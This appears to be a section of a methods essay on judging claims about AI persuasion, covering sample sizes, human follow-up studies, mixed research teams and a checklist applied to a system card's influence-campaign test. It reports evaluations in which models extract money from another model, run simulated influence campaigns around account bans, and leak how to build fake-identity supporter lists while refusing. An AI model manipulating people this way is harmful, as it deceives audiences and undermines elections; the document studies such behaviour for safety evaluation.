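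Many outputs from one model are a good sample for a claim about that model. OpenAI's 1,000 conversations show how often o1 gets money from GPT-4o under the instructions used, to within about 3 percentage points. It is a mistake to apply the same margin of error to a claim about people. Anthropic largely avoided this mistake in its 2024 study by recruiting nearly as many participants as it collected ratings.

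### What machine-learning teams can say in reply

Human studies are slow compared with release schedules, which can lead developers to test an unfinished model. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports two human persuasion tests run on a nearly finished version of the model. OpenAI judged that the results still held for the released version, which had a little more post-training. It ran its other tests on the final version, apart from expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour. This was probably harmless for a minor update, but post-training can matter a great deal, as the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o showed. By 2026, Anthropic was publishing a major system card about every two months, so a three-month follow-up would finish after the next model was out.

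This justifies running quick tests first, but not skipping other studies. A comparison with a neutral chat needs only a few hundred people if the effect is about 8 points. Developers can also publish follow-up results after release, when they could still change a model's safeguards.

Benchmarks are also a good way to find out what a model will attempt, as Akbulut and colleagues accept. If some behaviour predicted success in influencing people, it could serve as an early warning, though the manipulative cues in their study didn't predict it consistently.

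Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 300 election-related requests that broke its rules, and the model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them. In longer conversations with persistent users, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. One user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time, but while explaining why, it described how someone could make such a list. A survey experiment would be poorly suited to finding this kind of fault.

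Machine learning has also improved the human studies. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims. Checking them by hand at two minutes each would take one person almost eight years of full-time work, so without automation they could have covered only a small sample.

Social scientists' studies share some of the faults described here. Wardle and colleagues point out that research on using AI to correct false beliefs comes mostly from social psychology and relies on short-term changes in attitude. They also object that experimenters treat a chatbot as one fixed message, although every conversation takes a different course and people have very different ideas of what they are talking to. Chen and colleagues, who are political scientists, had a better placebo group in their 2026 experiments than Anthropic had two years earlier, but they also used paid survey participants and measured what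 people said within minutes of reading an argument.

### Mixed teams

The 2025 experiments at the UK AI Security Institute had ten authors. Several came with experience of persuasion research. Luke Hewitt had led the analysis of campaigns' own advertising tests, and Hause Lin and David Rand worked on the voter experiments. The published abstract doesn't credit individual tasks, but the work called for different kinds of training:

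| Part of the study | Training it calls for |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, neutral-chat control and one-month follow-up | Experimental social science |
| Choosing and wording 707 political stances | Political science and survey research |
| Training models to persuade, and one to predict attitude change | Machine learning |
| Checking claims with GPT-4o and testing it against people | Machine learning and professional fact-checking |

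As their main result, Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. A survey team working alone might not have been able to train the models, and a machine-learning team working alone might have settled for a model judge's estimate of the gain instead of measuring it in people.

A mixed team needs to bring in its social scientists before it builds the chatbot, because they can't add a missing control group after the data are collected. It helps if one person has the authority to delay the study over a design fault and another checks that each model, prompt and video works as planned. Budgets still limit mixed teams, and this team also relied on an online panel and on ratings taken straight after the conversation for its main results.

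### Questions for reading a persuasion claim

These questions work for a paper, a news story or a system card. The answers are for the influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's September 2026 card:

| Question | Answer for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Who was the audience? | Users simulated by Claude, on several invented social media platforms |
| What did the team measure? | How well the model ran a campaign lasting several simulated weeks, including how it coped with account bans |
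| What was the comparison? | Earlier Claude models, with no human campaigners and no audience left alone |
| How big was the sample? | Two scenarios, with eight attempts at each of three difficulty levels, and no people |
| What does the headline number mean? | The median score out of 32 at the hardest level, not a share of minds changed |
| Could the score have gone much higher? | No, and Anthropic says the test no longer clearly separates models near the threshold |
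| Is this the model the public uses? | No, it is a version with reduced safety training, and the fully trained versions refused the task |
| Has anyone checked the shortcut against people? | The card cites no such check and warns that success with simulated users may not carry over |
| Did the effect last? | Unknown, although lasting changes in belief are part of the definition of Tier 2 |
| Who ran the test? | Anthropic, on its own model |
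| Does the conclusion fit the evidence? | Yes, because Anthropic calls Tier 2 inconclusive and is developing a more realistic test |

Part of that test could use people without a real campaign. Anthropic could have the model campaign against an invented candidate. It could then show the model's posts to a random half of a group of consenting adults and ordinary political posts to the other half. Everyone would rate the candidate immediately afterwards and again a month later, and then be fully debriefed.
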